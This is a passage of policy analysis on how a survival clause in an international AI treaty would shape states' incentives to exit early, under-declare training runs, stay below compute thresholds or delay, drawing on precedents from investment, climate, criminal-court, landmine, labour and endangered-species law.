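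The direction of the main result is surprising, because a long survival period makes one-sided exit less attractive and so should lead governments to prefer ending the treaty by agreement. Wu argues that governments use exit as leverage. After one party leaves, existing investors keep their protection but new ones have none, which puts pressure on the other government to negotiate.

Wu's main example is Indonesia's treaty with Singapore, which Indonesia ended in June 2016 although Singapore was its largest foreign investor. Investments made before then kept their protection for ten years. An Indonesian official said that partners who wanted to extend the obligations would have to negotiate a new treaty, and the two countries signed one in 2018. Indonesia's intention to renegotiate is well documented, but nothing in the case suggests that the ten-year period influenced the decision.

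Other versions of the paper give only limited support. Wu (2023) reported similar coefficients, from 0.090 to 0.224, in October 2023 slides for *Strategized Exit*. A later draft, dated 27 February 2024 (Wu 2024), replaces clause length as the main factor with changes in a country's position in the World Bank's business ranking. Its abstract still associates one-sided exit with long survival periods, but its introduction reports that a better ranking has its strongest effect where the periods are short. The results table does not resolve this because it has no coefficient for clause length. Wu also accepts in this draft that clause length does not affect how long new investors go without protection, which weakens the explanation in the January version.

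The January regressions use only 189 to 212 observations. The more serious limit for a drafter is that they compare different ways of ending or changing a treaty, so they cannot show whether a long survival clause makes a state more likely to leave at all, or to leave earlier.

The idea of exit as leverage suggests a correction to the calculation, which assumes that a state that leaves permanently loses M, the value of membership. A state that expects to return on better terms loses less. If it expects to recover half of M, it finds leaving first as attractive as a state that values membership at only 15 units does. The other parties to an AI agreement might well offer such terms, since they would still be inspecting the state's old models but would know nothing about its new ones.

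### Three cases from other fields

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gas emissions, the Rome Statute of 1998 set up the International Criminal Court, and the Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines. Under each treaty, the date a state leaves affects which obligations it still has, although none has a survival clause like those in investment treaties.

| Exit | Trigger | Notice | Exit date | What happened around the exit date |
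|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Kyoto Protocol | Membership when the target period ended | 15 December 2011 | 15 December 2012 | The period ended on 31 December 2012 |
| Burundi, Rome Statute | An investigation already open at exit | 27 October 2016 | 27 October 2017 | Judges authorised an investigation on 25 October 2017 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, Ottawa Convention | Armed conflict at the end of the notice period | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | No armed conflict |
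| Finland, Ottawa Convention | Same | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | No armed conflict |
| Poland, Ottawa Convention | Same | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | No armed conflict |

#### Canada and the Kyoto Protocol

Canada had promised to keep its average emissions from 2008 to 2012 at 6 per cent below their 1990 level. Because the target covered the whole five years, nobody could establish a breach before the period ended. Countries that had emitted too much then had until November 2015 to buy credits from others. Withdrawal required one year's notice, so Canada had to announce its exit before the end of 2011 to leave before the period ended. It did so about two weeks before that deadline.

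The financial motive is on record, because Peter Kent, the environment minister, said that meeting the target would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The exact date also has a simpler explanation, since Kent announced the decision the day after a UN climate conference in Durban ended. But a notice in January would have come too late, and the government must have known that.

Canada's withdrawal also fits the calculation. Canada didn't have to stop emitting while it waited, so the notice period delayed nothing. It had already refused a target for the following period, so it gave up little by leaving. With both the loss from delay and the value of membership near zero, the inequality predicts an early exit at almost any value of q.

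#### Burundi and the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court's prosecutor opened a preliminary examination of political violence in Burundi in April 2016, and Burundi gave notice of withdrawal six months later. After leaving, Burundi would have to cooperate only with investigations that were already open, so it stood to gain by leaving before one began. The prosecutor applied for permission to investigate in September 2017. The judges granted permission two days before the exit date and kept their decision secret until 9 November. Burundi's government rejected the decision and said that it would not cooperate.

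Burundian officials accused the court of serving Western interests. The sequence of events suggests that they wanted to leave before an investigation opened, though they did not say so. South Africa and The Gambia, which were not under examination, gave notice within weeks of Burundi, so a wider protest by African governments partly explains Burundi's decision. Both countries revoked their notices in early 2017, but Burundi, which was under examination, went ahead with its withdrawal.

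The motive is clearer for the Philippines, which gave notice in March 2018, five weeks after the prosecutor began to examine President Rodrigo Duterte's campaign against drugs. Duterte gave the prosecutor's actions as one of his reasons. This time the state left well before the judges authorised an investigation, in September 2021. Leaving did not protect Duterte, because the court keeps its jurisdiction over crimes committed while a state was a member. Police in Manila arrested him on the court's warrant in March 2025.

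The two exits differ in what a government could gain from its timing. It can try to leave before a case opens, but it cannot change what happened during its membership. Similarly, a state that had already carried out an undeclared run under an AI agreement might avoid an inspection by leaving early, but it would still be liable if the survival clause also covered the run itself.

#### The Ottawa Convention

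Withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention normally takes effect after six months. If the state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, the withdrawal must wait until the conflict ends. A state that thinks it may need landmines in a future war therefore has to leave while it is still at peace.

The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawal in a joint statement in March 2025, citing the growing military threat from Russia and Belarus. Finland gave similar reasons. The threat explains why these states wanted to leave and is probably enough to explain the timing. The withdrawal rule gave them a further reason not to wait, but the joint statement did not base its recommendation on that rule.

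They would have faced the same problem as Ukraine, which was already at war and so could not complete a withdrawal from the convention. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention instead, and other members objected that the convention does not allow this.

A rule of this kind makes a state leave merely because the trigger might occur. An AI agreement that barred exit during an open dispute could likewise lead a government to leave because it expected an accusation, even if it had not yet decided to train AI models outside the agreement.

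### When the state controls the activity

The governments in these cases had little control over when the trigger occurred. Foreign companies decided when to invest in Italy, Canada could not stop emitting for a year, and judges in The Hague decided when to open an investigation. To change the order of events, a government had to move its exit. A government that plans a training run can also move the run. It can leave when it likes and start training the day after, so a run that begins soon after an exit date would be the sign of strategic timing.

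Two withdrawals from arms control treaties fit that pattern. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on 13 June 2002, after six months' notice, and broke ground for missile silos in Alaska two days later. It left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty on 2 August 2019 and on 18 August tested a cruise missile with a range the treaty had prohibited. Both times, the government had used the notice period to prepare. This supports the earlier point that a notice period may delay a state by much less than its full length.

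Both treaties banned the activity outright and had no survival clause. The United States left so that it could do something they banned. A state under an activity-based clause could train lawfully as a member and would leave only to avoid later obligations. That is a weaker motive, and none of the cases shows how much it would add to the incentive to leave. The cases also don't show how many governments considered leaving early but stayed, since those governments have no exit date to study. The numerical thresholds in the example remain untested.

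A government also has less control over the date when private companies do the training. It can forbid a run until the exit date, but a company with a data centre ready in March may lose customers and staff if it must wait until December. The government would have to count those losses in d, the monthly cost of delay, and the company would have good reason to lobby against leaving.

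## Testing whether the clause rewards under-declaration

A government that neither leaves early nor moves its training runs can still escape the obligations that survive exit if the other parties never learn of a run. The example clause covers every model from a covered run during membership, declared or not. In practice, inspectors can ask to see only the models they know about, and after a state leaves, they rely on its past declarations to know which models exist. Declaring a run would otherwise bind the state to the agreement's rules only while it is a member, but the survival clause adds five years of obligations after it leaves.

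### The declaration test

A state does at least as well by declaring a run as by hiding it when

pP ≥ B

where p is the chance that the other parties detect an undeclared run, P is the penalty and B is the burden the state would avoid by not declaring. The chance of detection therefore has to be at least B/P.

Suppose a state has just carried out one covered run and will certainly leave in three years. The penalty for not declaring the run is 100 units, and the other parties can impose it even after the exit date. While inspectors have access, they have a 5 per cent chance each year of detecting the run. Their chance of missing it for three years is 0.95³, or 86 per cent, so their chance of detecting it is 14 per cent. Over eight years, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 per cent.

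Without a survival clause, not declaring the run saves the state only the 5 units it would lose as a member. Declaring is worthwhile if the chance of detection is at least 5 per cent. The actual chance is 14 per cent, so the state declares.

If the limits on the model survive for five years but inspection ends on the exit date, the state avoids 5 + 4 × 5 = 25 units by hiding the run. It now declares only if the chance of detection reaches 25 per cent. Inspectors still have only three years to find the run, which gives them a 14 per cent chance, so the state does better to hide it. If inspection also survives, inspectors have eight years, the chance rises to 34 per cent, and the state declares the run.

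| What survives for five years | Burden avoided | Detection chance needed | Actual chance | Yearly chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Limits only | 25 | 25% | 14% | 9.1% |
| Limits and inspection | 25 | 25% | 34% | 3.5% |

Continuing the limits without inspection is the worst combination because it adds 20 units to the burden of declaring but no time for detection. Five more years of inspection add about 19 units to the expected penalty, which almost cancels the extra burden. The state's net gain from declaring is then 8.7 units, compared with 9.3 without the clause, so continued inspection nearly restores the original incentive to be honest.

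The burden of 4 units a year in the example covers inspections as well as limits, so it should fall somewhat if inspections end. If the limits alone impose a burden of less than about 1.9 units a year, the state would declare even if inspections ended. A drafter therefore needs separate estimates of the burden from inspections and the burden from limits. A ban on training the model further, for instance, could burden a state much more than a duty to keep it secure.

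### What changes the result

Even when inspection survives, the state does better to hide the run if the survival period is longer than about 12 years. Each extra year adds 4 units to the burden, but it adds less to the expected penalty than the year before, because inspectors may already have found the run. The first year after exit adds 4.3 units to the expected penalty and the fifth adds 3.5. With the 20-year period common in investment treaties, the chance of detection would have to be 85 per cent to make hiding the run unattractive, but it would be 69 per cent.

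Few governments are certain to leave. If a state leaves after three years with probability q and otherwise stays under inspection for all eight, under-declaring lets it avoid an expected burden of 5 + 20q. If the limits survive its exit but inspection does not, the state declares as long as q is below 0.73. The states most likely to leave early therefore have the strongest incentive to under-declare.

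The number of runs matters if the penalty is the same however many a state hides. Three undeclared runs save 75 units. If each has a separate 5 per cent chance of detection each year, inspectors with eight years have a 71 per cent chance of finding at least one. A single penalty of 100 units would then have an expected value of 71, slightly less than the state saves by hiding the runs. A penalty for each run would leave the earlier result unchanged.

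A penalty of 100 is also severe, equal to more than eight years' delay and over three times the value of membership. If the other parties can do no worse than expel the state, it loses at most 30 units. Even without a survival clause, it would then declare only if the chance of detection were at least 17 per cent. The actual chance is 14 per cent, so it would not declare. Expulsion is an even weaker threat to a government that already intends to leave.

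Detection doesn't depend on inspectors alone. *Article X* of the treaty text on the book's website makes the parties' own information gathering a key source for the new agency and provides for confidential reporting channels. If such sources gave about a 2.6 per cent chance of detection each year after exit, the state would declare even if only the limits survived. That is roughly half the rate assumed for inspectors, and both rates are guesses.

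Sometimes a company hides a run from its own government. Under Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a state that discovers a run above the permitted size must report and halt it. A similar duty could apply to covered runs that a company failed to report. If the government discovered such a run two years later, inspectors would have only a 5 per cent chance of finding it in the year before exit. Five more years of inspection would raise the chance to 26 per cent. Reporting would then still be worthwhile, provided the other parties did not penalise the government for the company's silence.

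### When penalties end at the exit date

A state that leaves the agreement is still liable for breaches it committed as a member, but the other parties may have no way to enforce that liability. The International Criminal Court likewise could not arrest Duterte itself and needed the police in Manila to do it.

If the other parties can impose no penalty after the exit date, only detection during membership counts. The chance of being penalised for an undeclared run is then 14 per cent whether or not inspection survives, and a state facing 25 units of burden does not declare. A partial penalty after exit could be enough to make it declare. If inspection survives and an undeclared run found during membership still carries a penalty of 100 units, the penalty after exit has to be at least 55.

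A coalition that cannot penalise a former party for an undeclared run may also be unable to enforce the limits on a declared one. If so, the surviving burden would be close to zero, and the state would have the same reason to declare as it would without a clause. The incentive to hide a run is strongest when obligations on declared models still have force but penalties for undeclared ones do not. This combination is quite plausible, because a former party that turns inspectors away does so openly, whereas the remaining parties would have to prove that an undeclared run took place. Some governments would also honour a declared obligation because their own courts or parliaments expected it.

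The protective actions in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would not fill this gap, because a false declaration made several years earlier about an ordinary model is not evidence that a former party is working towards superintelligence. In the negotiations for the Paris climate agreement, AILAC, a group of Latin American countries, proposed that a withdrawal take effect only after the state had fulfilled all duties connected to its current commitment. In an AI agreement, such a rule would keep a state subject to penalties until it resolved a known breach, but a state could still leave if nobody had discovered its breach.

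### Under-declaring instead of leaving

The earlier calculation compared leaving first with training openly as a member. A dishonest government could also train as a member without declaring the run, which changes the advice on notice periods. With a 12-month notice period, the state that is certain to leave loses 12 units by leaving before the run. If only the limits survive, it loses 25 units by training and declaring the run and an expected 14 by training without declaring it, so it loses least by leaving first.

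With a notice period of 24 months, the state loses 24 units by leaving first, so hiding the run becomes the option with the smallest loss. The longer notice period keeps the state in the agreement, but the state makes a false declaration. If inspection survives as well, the state loses 34 units by hiding the run, 25 by declaring it and 24 by leaving, so it is almost indifferent between declaring and leaving. A drafter who lengthens the notice period to discourage early exit should therefore check that inspection outlasts membership too.

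### Keeping a run below the threshold

A state can also avoid the clause lawfully by keeping a training run small enough to fall outside the rules. Better inspection does not deter this, because the state reports nothing false and risks no penalty. Its only loss is that a smaller run produces a weaker model.

Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year. At that pace, a state that halves its training run gets a model about 7.6 months behind the one it wanted. If it loses 1 unit for each month of delay, it loses about 7.6 units, which is more than the 5 it would save without a survival clause but much less than the 25 it would save with one. In general, a state could justify shrinking a run by a factor of up to 1.6 to save 5 units, or almost 10 to save 25.

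Whether the clause rewards under-declaration therefore depends on the threshold. According to Scher and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If an agreement covered runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a state planning a model of that size would have to accept a delay of about 18 months to stay below the threshold, and it would do so only if the agreement had the survival clause. If the threshold were 10²² FLOP, the delay would be more than five years, and declaring would be better with or without the clause. A low threshold is harder to stay below, but it also subjects many more ordinary runs to the rules.

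When states declare training runs just below a threshold, they may be lawfully keeping the runs small or reporting false figures. These cases need different remedies, because inspectors can correct a false figure but cannot make a state train a larger model.

### French firms with 49 employees

French labour law provides an unusually good test of this difference. Firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council to represent staff, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012, revised 2016) used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to compare the number of firms of each size with the smooth pattern that firm sizes usually follow. There were more firms just below 50 employees than the pattern predicts, and fewer above.

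In Garicano and colleagues' model, a manager weighs the profit from growing against the cost of the extra rules. Firms that would otherwise be moderately larger stay at 49 employees, while the most productive ones grow anyway and accept the rules. Garicano and colleagues used the distortion in firm sizes to estimate that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour would. They estimated the loss to the economy at 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could adjust fully.

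Much of this apparent restraint may have been under-reporting. The usual data came from tax returns, on which employers reported their own workforce size. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) recalculated workforce size from individual employees' payroll records, using the same definition, and found that the spike at 49 employees disappeared.

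In a companion policy brief, *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) found that the share of firms declaring too few employees jumped from about 50 to 70 per cent at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, and firms with 51 to leave out two. At any given size, at most a fifth of firms declared the exact number, so many errors were probably innocent, but carelessness would not explain a jump at exactly the point where under-reporting began to benefit firms.

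Employers faced no real penalty for a wrong headcount on a tax return, but errors in their payroll records could lead to heavy fines. They were much more accurate in the payroll records, as the declaration test predicts. But payroll software produced those records automatically, which probably explains part of the difference.

Under-reporting also seems to have helped firms avoid works councils. The share of firms that had a council, or were trying to elect one, rose from about 25 to 60 per cent once the declared workforce passed 49. Trade unions looking for firms without a council could usually see only the declared figure. The legal obligation depended on a different measure of the workforce, which was complicated to calculate and which firms did not have to publish.

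The two research teams still disagree about how much the rules constrain firms. Garicano and colleagues report that their results hold when they allow for evasion. Askenazy and colleagues find only limited effects on growth and suspect that the true economic cost is smaller. The declared figures could not separate firms that stayed small from firms that misreported their size, and this finding is more useful for an AI agreement. Inspectors would likewise need a measure of training that doesn't come from the declaration itself.

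### Landowners who cut their trees early

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 gave some landowners a lawful way to avoid an obligation before it arose. An owner may not kill a red-cockaded woodpecker or damage the habitat it lives in. The bird nests in old pines, and the restrictions apply only once it is there, so an owner who fells the trees before any birds arrive breaks no law. In the mid-1990s, protecting the habitat of a single colony meant giving up timber worth between $30,000 and $200,000.

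In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) studied 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. They tested whether owners with more woodpeckers nearby cut their trees sooner, controlling for the age and value of the timber, the type of pine and the productivity of the land. A 50-year-old stand had a 44.1 per cent chance of being felled during the period if there were no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9 per cent chance if there were 171.

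Owners in areas with many colonies also cut their trees 2.5 to 3.3 years younger than owners in areas with few. Lueck and Michael think a few owners probably made large changes. If a tenth of owners felled trees at 40 years instead of 70, the average felling age would fall by three years. The effect was not statistically significant when Lueck and Michael counted only colonies within five miles, which weakens the evidence. Their model also leaves out owners who illegally killed the birds, so the results measure only lawful avoidance.

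In *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, Zhang similarly found that owners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut timber and to clear whole stands. In *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species*, List, Margolis and Osgood (2006) estimated that the Act brought land development forward by about a year.

The effect seems to have faded when the obligations became lighter. *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, a draft paper by Lueck and Michael (2004), found little sign of early cutting in a survey covering 1993 to 1997. By then, the wildlife service had proposed halving the old pine forest required for each colony, and in 1995 it introduced agreements that capped an owner's obligations. Under these agreements, according to News From The States, officials count the birds when the owner joins, and the owner must maintain at least that number.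 If more arrive, the owner can remove their nesting trees after giving 60 days' notice. The survey covered only 530 owners and had less information about their timber, so it could have missed a small effect.

Even before these changes, most owners near woodpeckers apparently did not alter their plans. A survival clause may likewise have little effect on the average state. But only a few members of an AI agreement would be able to carry out covered runs, and a large response by one of them would matter more than the average response.

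### AI developers and compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act offers the closest current comparison. The European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must notify the Commission of any such model. A developer could avoid this presumption by training with slightly less compute, or could exceed the threshold and fail to notify the Commission.

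It is too early to tell whether developers do either. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers were to begin only a year later. On that schedule, the Commission has had those powers for about two months as of October 2026, and developers' behaviour during the year before is weak evidence of how they respond to penalties.

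There are also few developers. One chapter of the EU's code of practice assumes that only about 5 to 15 will have to meet the duties for systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A spike like the one at 49 employees would be hard to recognise among so few. Researchers also lack an equivalent of the French payroll records. Developers publish so little that Scher and colleagues could find confident estimates of training compute for only some well-known models.

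Some estimates put hundreds of models above 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years, so more data may come. But the Commission is reviewing that threshold, and moving it would also change which models developers have a reason to keep below it. The new data would also be about companies that want to keep selling in the EU. A state about to leave an AI agreement has less to lose from being caught under-declaring, so honest reporting by those companies would not show that such a state would declare its runs.

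## Testing whether the clause rewards delay

A survival clause can also lead a state to delay, either before or after it leaves. Under the example clause, a member that might leave can postpone a covered run until it has decided whether to leave. A former party can wait for the limits on its old models to end before training those models further or using them more widely. A longer survival period gives the member more reason to postpone the run, but it can lead the former party to act sooner.

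### Waiting for the survival period to end

Horn (2022), in *Investment Treaty Reform when Regulatory Chill Causes Global Warming*, models this choice for a country that has left an investment treaty. A foreign company owns a plant there whose climate damage outweighs its benefits, such as jobs, so the country would like to close it. If the country closes the plant during the survival period, it must pay the company all the profits the plant would still have earned. After the period ends, it can close the plant and pay nothing.

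Suppose the plant earns 10 a year, does net harm of 15 a year to the host and has 30 years of life left. These figures are invented, but the rule is Horn's. Closing at once costs the host 10 × 30 = 300. Waiting costs 15 for each year of the survival period. The two are equal when

survival period = (yearly profit × years of plant life left) / yearly net harm

which here gives 300/15 = 20 years. The host waits if the period is shorter than that and closes the plant at once if it is longer.

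| Survival period | Cost of waiting | Cost of closing at once | Years the plant keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 years | 75 | 300 | 5 |
| 10 years | 150 | 300 | 10 |
| 19 years | 285 | 300 | 19 |
| 25 years | 375 | 300 | 0 |

A host that intends to pay should do so immediately, because each year of delay adds 15 in harm and takes only 10 off the compensation. But a host that has delayed long enough does better to keep waiting. Fifteen years into a 25-year period, compensation has fallen to 150, which equals the harm from waiting out the last ten years. After that, the harm from waiting is less than the compensation.

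All this assumes that the yearly harm exceeds the yearly profit. If the harm were only 8, the host would never close the plant during the survival period, however long it was.

### Why a shorter period can cause delay

Critics of investment treaties often call for shorter survival periods so that governments can act on climate change sooner, and the reform of the Energy Charter Treaty included such a cut. Horn concludes that such a cut can delay action instead. If the period in the example falls from 25 years to ten, the host lets the plant run for ten years instead of closing it at once. The host saves 150, but the company receives 100 in profits instead of 300 in compensation. Together they are 50 worse off, before counting the damage to other countries.

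A cut from ten years to five helps, because the host was waiting anyway and now waits five years less. Abolishing the period also works, since the host can then close the plant immediately without paying. Cuts are harmful only if they start above the break-even period and end below it. Horn therefore advises a drafter who wants immediate closure to lengthen the period if they cannot abolish it.

The result depends heavily on how tribunals calculate compensation. Horn assumes that a host that closes the plant in the last year of protection owes the profits for every remaining year of the plant's life, even those after protection ends. If the host owed only the profits up to the end of the survival period, closing at once would cost it 10 for each year of the period, and waiting would cost it 15. It would then close the plant at once however long the period was, so shortening the period could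 not cause delay. According to Horn, tribunals commonly award an investor's full discounted future earnings, though some have awarded less.

Horn also leaves out interest, and notes that including it would not change the general result, though it does change the break-even period. If both sides discount future amounts at 5 per cent a year, that period falls from 20 years to about 15. If the tribunal uses 5 per cent but the government cares less about the future and uses 10 per cent, the government waits however long the period is. A minister who expects to be out of office in three years may discount the future even more heavily.

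Finally, Horn finds that the host could not gain by postponing its withdrawal. With a ten-year period, leaving a year later means 11 years of harm instead of ten. With a 25-year period, the same delay takes 10 off the compensation but adds 15 in harm. This agrees with the earlier finding that a state sure to leave should go early if the survival period starts on the exit date. But in Horn's model membership has no value of its own and the plant already exists, so the model cannot show whether a member would put off new activity.

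### A former party with a restricted model

A former party to an AI agreement faces a similar choice if it wants to train an old model further but the surviving limits forbid it. Suppose the restriction costs the state 4 units a year and release costs 15. If the limits survive for five years, waiting costs 20, so the state pays for release at once. If they survive for three years, waiting costs only 12, so it waits. The break-even period is 3.75 years.

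A host country that compensates an investor has complied with the treaty. The example clause has no equivalent option, so a former party that ignores the limits on its model has broken the agreement. It can wait, ask the other parties to release it, or breach the clause and accept the penalty. If it expects a penalty of 15, the arithmetic is the same as before, and the state breaches a five-year clause but obeys a three-year one. The conclusion for a drafter is reversed, however, because the other parties now want the state to wait, and a shorter period improves compliance while it lasts.

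Horn's concern does carry over when the forbidden change would make the model safer. Suppose the former party discovers that its old model gives users dangerous help with weapons, and can repair this only through further training. The state loses 3 units a year while the flaw remains, and the expected penalty for unauthorised training is 12. Under a five-year clause, the state would lose 15 by waiting for the clause to expire, so it repairs the model at once. Under a three-year clause, it would lose only 9, so it leaves the flaw in place for three years. The other parties might well consent to a repair, but they would first have to check that the state was not using it to make the model more capable.

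If the state would never breach the clause and the other parties would never release the state from it, the repair happens only when the survival period ends. Shortening the period then always makes the repair happen sooner.

### A new model in place of the old one

A plant may be worth waiting for, but a model loses value much faster. The former party may prefer to train a new model that falls outside the clause and delete the old one. In the earlier example, the training run costs 8 units in computing today and about 2 a year later. Waiting one year therefore costs 6 in total, with 4 in surviving burden and 2 in computing. If computing costs keep falling at that pace, waiting two years costs 8.5, with 8 in burden and 0.5 in computing. The former party does best to wait one year.

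Any survival period longer than 18 months then leads to the same one-year wait, so extending it from five years to ten makes no difference. This assumes that the state still has enough chips for the new run, and that the other parties believe it has deleted the old model and end their inspections.

Horn and Sanctuary (2023), in *Investment Treaties and the Replacement of Stranded Investment*, extend the investment problem by letting the company build a new plant after the host closes a harmful one. The company chooses how clean to make the new plant. Without a treaty, it has to make the plant clean enough that the host won't close it. With a treaty, the host may have to pay compensation for closing the new plant too, so the company can choose a dirtier design. Because the host expects this, it has less reason to close the old plant. Horn and Sanctuary conclude that the treaty harms the environment,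 even though it can encourage a replacement that is cleaner than the original.

In the paper's model, the treaty protects the new plant, while an activity-based clause leaves the new AI model free of obligations. In both cases, the builder has less reason to limit the harm the replacement might do. The other parties to an AI agreement may therefore prefer that a former party keep using its old, inspected model rather than replace it quickly.

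Horn and Sanctuary also raise the question of whether a replacement counts as a new investment or as a modification of the old one. The example clause applies to each model that "resulted from" a covered run during membership. An old model with some further training would probably still be covered, and a model trained from scratch would not. A new model trained on the old one's outputs is harder to classify. If the clause covered it, replacing the old model this way would no longer free the state from its obligations.

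### Holding back a run before a possible exit

The early-exit calculation compared training now with leaving now. A member that doesn't yet know whether it will leave can also keep its training run on hold until it knows. Suppose an election in six months will decide whether the state leaves, and until then the chance of leaving is 0.5. A state that waits will train as a member if it stays, or after the 12-month notice period if it leaves. The table shows the expected loss under each plan, including the value of membership that a state gives up if it leaves when it would otherwise have stayed.

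| Plan | One run | Three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Train now as a member | 15 | 45 |
| Give notice now and leave | 27 | 27 |
| Wait six months, then decide | 14.5 | 19.5 |
| Give notice now, wait six months and revoke the notice if staying | 11.5 | 16.5 |

Without the survival clause, training now would mean a loss of 5 units for one run and 15 for three, and would be the best plan in both columns, so the clause causes the wait. The clause also has less effect on early exit than the earlier calculation suggested. In that calculation, a state with three runs and a 0.5 chance of leaving was well above the threshold for leaving before it trained, but if it expects an answer soon, it does better to remain a member for now and train nothing. Giving notice as a precaution reduces the loss further if the announcement does no damage and the state can take it back.

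The longer the survival period, the longer such a state will wait. With one run and no precautionary notice, it would hold back for up to 2.5 months under a three-year clause, 6.5 months under a five-year clause, and 16.5 months under a ten-year clause. A drafter who lengthened the period to make former parties act promptly, as Horn's model suggests, would give undecided members more reason to put off their runs.

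### Investment under agreements that expire

Research on climate agreements has a related result about what states do before an agreement's terms change. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) brings together models in which each country can meet its energy needs with fossil fuels or by investing in green technology. The countries agree on emissions limits but leave investment to each government, partly because outsiders would find investment hard to verify. In the basic version, the countries are identical, and all of them take part and keep to the limits.

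A country with good technology can reduce its emissions cheaply, so other countries can demand larger cuts from it when they negotiate new limits. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Governments expect these demands and invest less in technology when negotiations are near.

Harstad (2010), in *Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Games*, works out when investment falls under an agreement that fixes limits for several periods. A country invests until the benefit of one more unit of technology equals its effective cost, which is

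- c(1 − δs) in every period except the last
- c(1 − δs/n) in the last period

Here c is the price of a unit of technology, s the share of it that survives into the next period, δ the weight the country gives to that period and n the number of countries. Technology that survives saves the country some of its next investment. The country keeps that whole saving while the limits are fixed, but only 1/n of it after new negotiations. If c is 10, δs is 0.5 and there are five countries, the effective cost of a unit is 5 in the early periods and 9 in the last. Investment stays at the ideal level until the last period and then drops.

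Under short agreements, countries that always negotiate after they have invested may invest even less than they would with no agreement. The survey shows that this loss can outweigh the benefit of lower emissions, especially when there are many countries and the technology is expensive and long-lasting. Stricter limits are one remedy. In *Climate Contracts*, Harstad (2012) finds that the best agreement is more ambitious if it is short, and becomes harder to satisfy as it nears its end.

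But renegotiation doesn't always reduce investment. In the 2010 paper, Harstad also considers an agreement whose old limits stay in force unless the parties agree on new ones. If those limits are strict, a country with poor technology badly needs a new deal and has to make concessions to get it. Countries then invest the ideal amount to avoid that position. This result assumes that countries would obey the old limits, however strict, if they couldn't agree on new ones. They invest too little when the alternative to a new deal is no agreement.

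There is little evidence on whether governments behave this way. Harstad notes in his survey that there have been only two global climate agreements, Kyoto and Paris. He quotes a 2008 newspaper report as evidence of the hold-up problem. In it, countries seeking concessions said that Denmark had an advantage because it already relied more on renewable energy. The report shows that negotiators used the argument, but not that any government had invested less because of it.

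#### Delay as a reason to join

*Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2012) finds that the hold-up problem can also bring more countries into an agreement. In a simple model of climate agreements, no more than three countries join, because each new member makes all the others cut their emissions further and staying out soon becomes more attractive than joining. In Battaglini and Harstad's model, members also decide how long the agreement lasts. If a country they expected to join stays out, they sign only a short agreement, hoping the country will join the next one. Because new negotiations are near, they invest little in the meantime and later emit more, which also harms the country that stayed out. That makes staying out less attractive, so a large group can form and sign a long agreement without ever having to carry out the threat of a short one.

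The size of the group depends strongly on the assumptions. Under the formulas in Harstad's survey, the group can have at most 21 countries if they value the next period 0.9 times as much as the present one and the cost of technology rises as steeply as the loss from using less energy. If the cost of technology rises twice as steeply, the limit is four. The survey also reports that when Eichner and Kollenbach changed the order of decisions so that no hold-up problem arose, the group stayed small. Kovac and Schmidt, however, obtained large groups without a hold-up problem by ruling out one-period agreements.

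In an AI agreement, the threat would work only against a state that benefits from the activity the members put off. An outsider might regret a delay in safety research if it had hoped to use the results. But it would have little reason to object if its rivals postponed their largest training runs, and might stay out longer to catch up.

### Which delays do harm

In the climate models, delay is harmful because one country's green technology also benefits the others. A covered run may instead put other countries at risk. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement to postpone superintelligence, so a state that put off a very large run for fear of the burden that would remain after withdrawal would be serving the agreement's purpose.

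Whether a delay helps the other parties also depends on whether the state then leaves the agreement. If it waits six months for an election and then gives notice, it trains its model 18 months late and outside the agreement. If it had trained at once, the other parties could have inspected the model for five years after the state left. The delay leaves them worse off if they value each year of inspections and limits more than about 3.6 months of delay. If the state stays in the agreement instead, they get a six-month delay and can still inspect the model.

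Delay is harder to justify for work that tells the parties about a risk or reduces it, such as registering a model, testing it for dangerous abilities or making it safer. The example clause gives a state little reason to put off registration, because it covers unregistered models too. If the clause covered only registered models, a state that expected to leave could finish a training run and put off registering the model until after its exit date, when it would no longer have to register it.

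Evaluation creates a similar problem if a bad result leads to stricter limits. Suppose finding dangerous abilities would raise the surviving burden from 4 to 6 units a year, a total increase of 10 units over five years. If the chance of a bad result and the chance of leaving are both 0.5, a state gains an expected 2.5 units by postponing the test until after its exit date. That is much less than it could gain by holding back a run, but the state gives up almost nothing by postponing a test and may use the model the whole time.

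Safety work is the closest equivalent to green technology in Harstad's models. A state that has found a cheap way to monitor its AI systems can accept stricter rules more easily, so the other parties may demand that it does. Finke's proposed five-year term could therefore lead a state to hold back safety work in the final year to keep a stronger position in the next talks. But if the conditions for raising the compute limit included better safety methods, a state that wanted larger training runs would have a reason to develop those methods before the talks began.

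## Estimating how far the clause reassures other parties

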